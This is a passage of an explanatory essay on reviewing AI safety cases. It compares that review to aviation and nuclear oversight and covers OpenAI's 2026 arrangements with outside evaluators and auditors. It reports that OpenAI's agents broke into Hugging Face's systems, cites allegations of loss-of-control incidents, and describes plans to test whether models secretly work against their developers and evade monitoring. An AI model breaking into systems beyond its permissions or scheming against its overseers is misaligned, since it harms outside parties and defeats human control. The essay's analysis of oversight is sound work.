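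- **Oversight:** DeepMind compared the supervision of AI with that of employees, but AI works faster, produces more than people can read, and can make the same mistake everywhere at once.
- **Organisation:** Testing a product is never enough in aviation or nuclear power. The company also has to show that its processes and management are sound.

Having a second team write a counter-case goes further than Haddon-Cave's "Risk Cases". He wanted safety cases to start from the risks, but the people writing them would still be defending their own system. A second team has no such interest, so a counter-case is a better remedy for confirmation bias. It is also harder to fake than an approval, because nobody can write a detailed argument against a safety case without reading it. QinetiQ was able to sign off the Nimrod's safety case without opening the reports behind it.

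However, a team whose job is to object will always find something, and a long list of objections can hide the serious one. Somebody with authority has to decide between the two sides and explain the decision. The two teams may also share an assumption that neither questions. For example, if both use the same model to search for weaknesses, they may overlook the same ones.

Time is a smaller obstacle than it seems. The review took about four person-months, or about three weeks for six people working full-time. That covered only one round, and DeepMind would need time to respond. But the reviewers spent part of their effort working out things the company already knew, such as what the system consisted of. If they had worked more closely with the company, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

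### Who is to review, and when

OpenAI had an early example in July 2026 of why a review before launch isn't enough. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model for long tasks, staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Somebody at OpenAI can evidently restrict a model's use, despite the gaps in the public documents. But withdrawing a model that a few people are trying out is much easier than withdrawing one that reviews most of the company's code.

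In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that companies should need structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

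The proposal moves the review from release to training, when an agent may already be able to act on the company's systems. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 had covered internal use in only some cases.

| Reviewer | When | What the companies or the law have committed to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own staff | Before a model moves on to the next stage: research, internal use, then public use | A safety review at each step, which OpenAI described as in place on 18 November 2026 |
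| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | A first phase, under agreements signed on 16 November 2026 | Access to selected models, data, code and staff at OpenAI |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | While they are embedded in the company | Employee-level access, pledged in September 2026 |
| Independent auditors in Illinois | Every year from 2028 | Audits that the state's law will require |

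At OpenAI, the decisions "may be reviewed" with an advisory group and overseen by a board committee, but the wording does not specify which ones. A British nuclear operator, by contrast, must grade each change, and the grade determines who reviews it.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each of the four outside organisations will do. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will assess alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. California sued OpenAI in the same week. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents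 that showed a loss of control.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose its evaluators well, but argues that the agreements fall short of this promise. Access that depends on what each evaluation needs is narrower than an employee's, because an employee can notice a problem that nobody planned to look for.

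Under the arrangement, Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately, though it may report a refusal to confirm. These terms are much better than QinetiQ's vague role on the Nimrod, but they would make it hard to report a problem that employees know about and nobody has written down, such as reviewers no longer reading the code.

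As ITPro describes them, none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI could keep working safely with its agents switched off. METR's work on monitoring may come closest. A yearly audit like the one planned in Illinois would suit slow changes, since an auditor could compare the number of unread code changes or permission exceptions with the previous year's. An auditor who saw only the company's written policies would miss the difference, because the text would be the same in both years.
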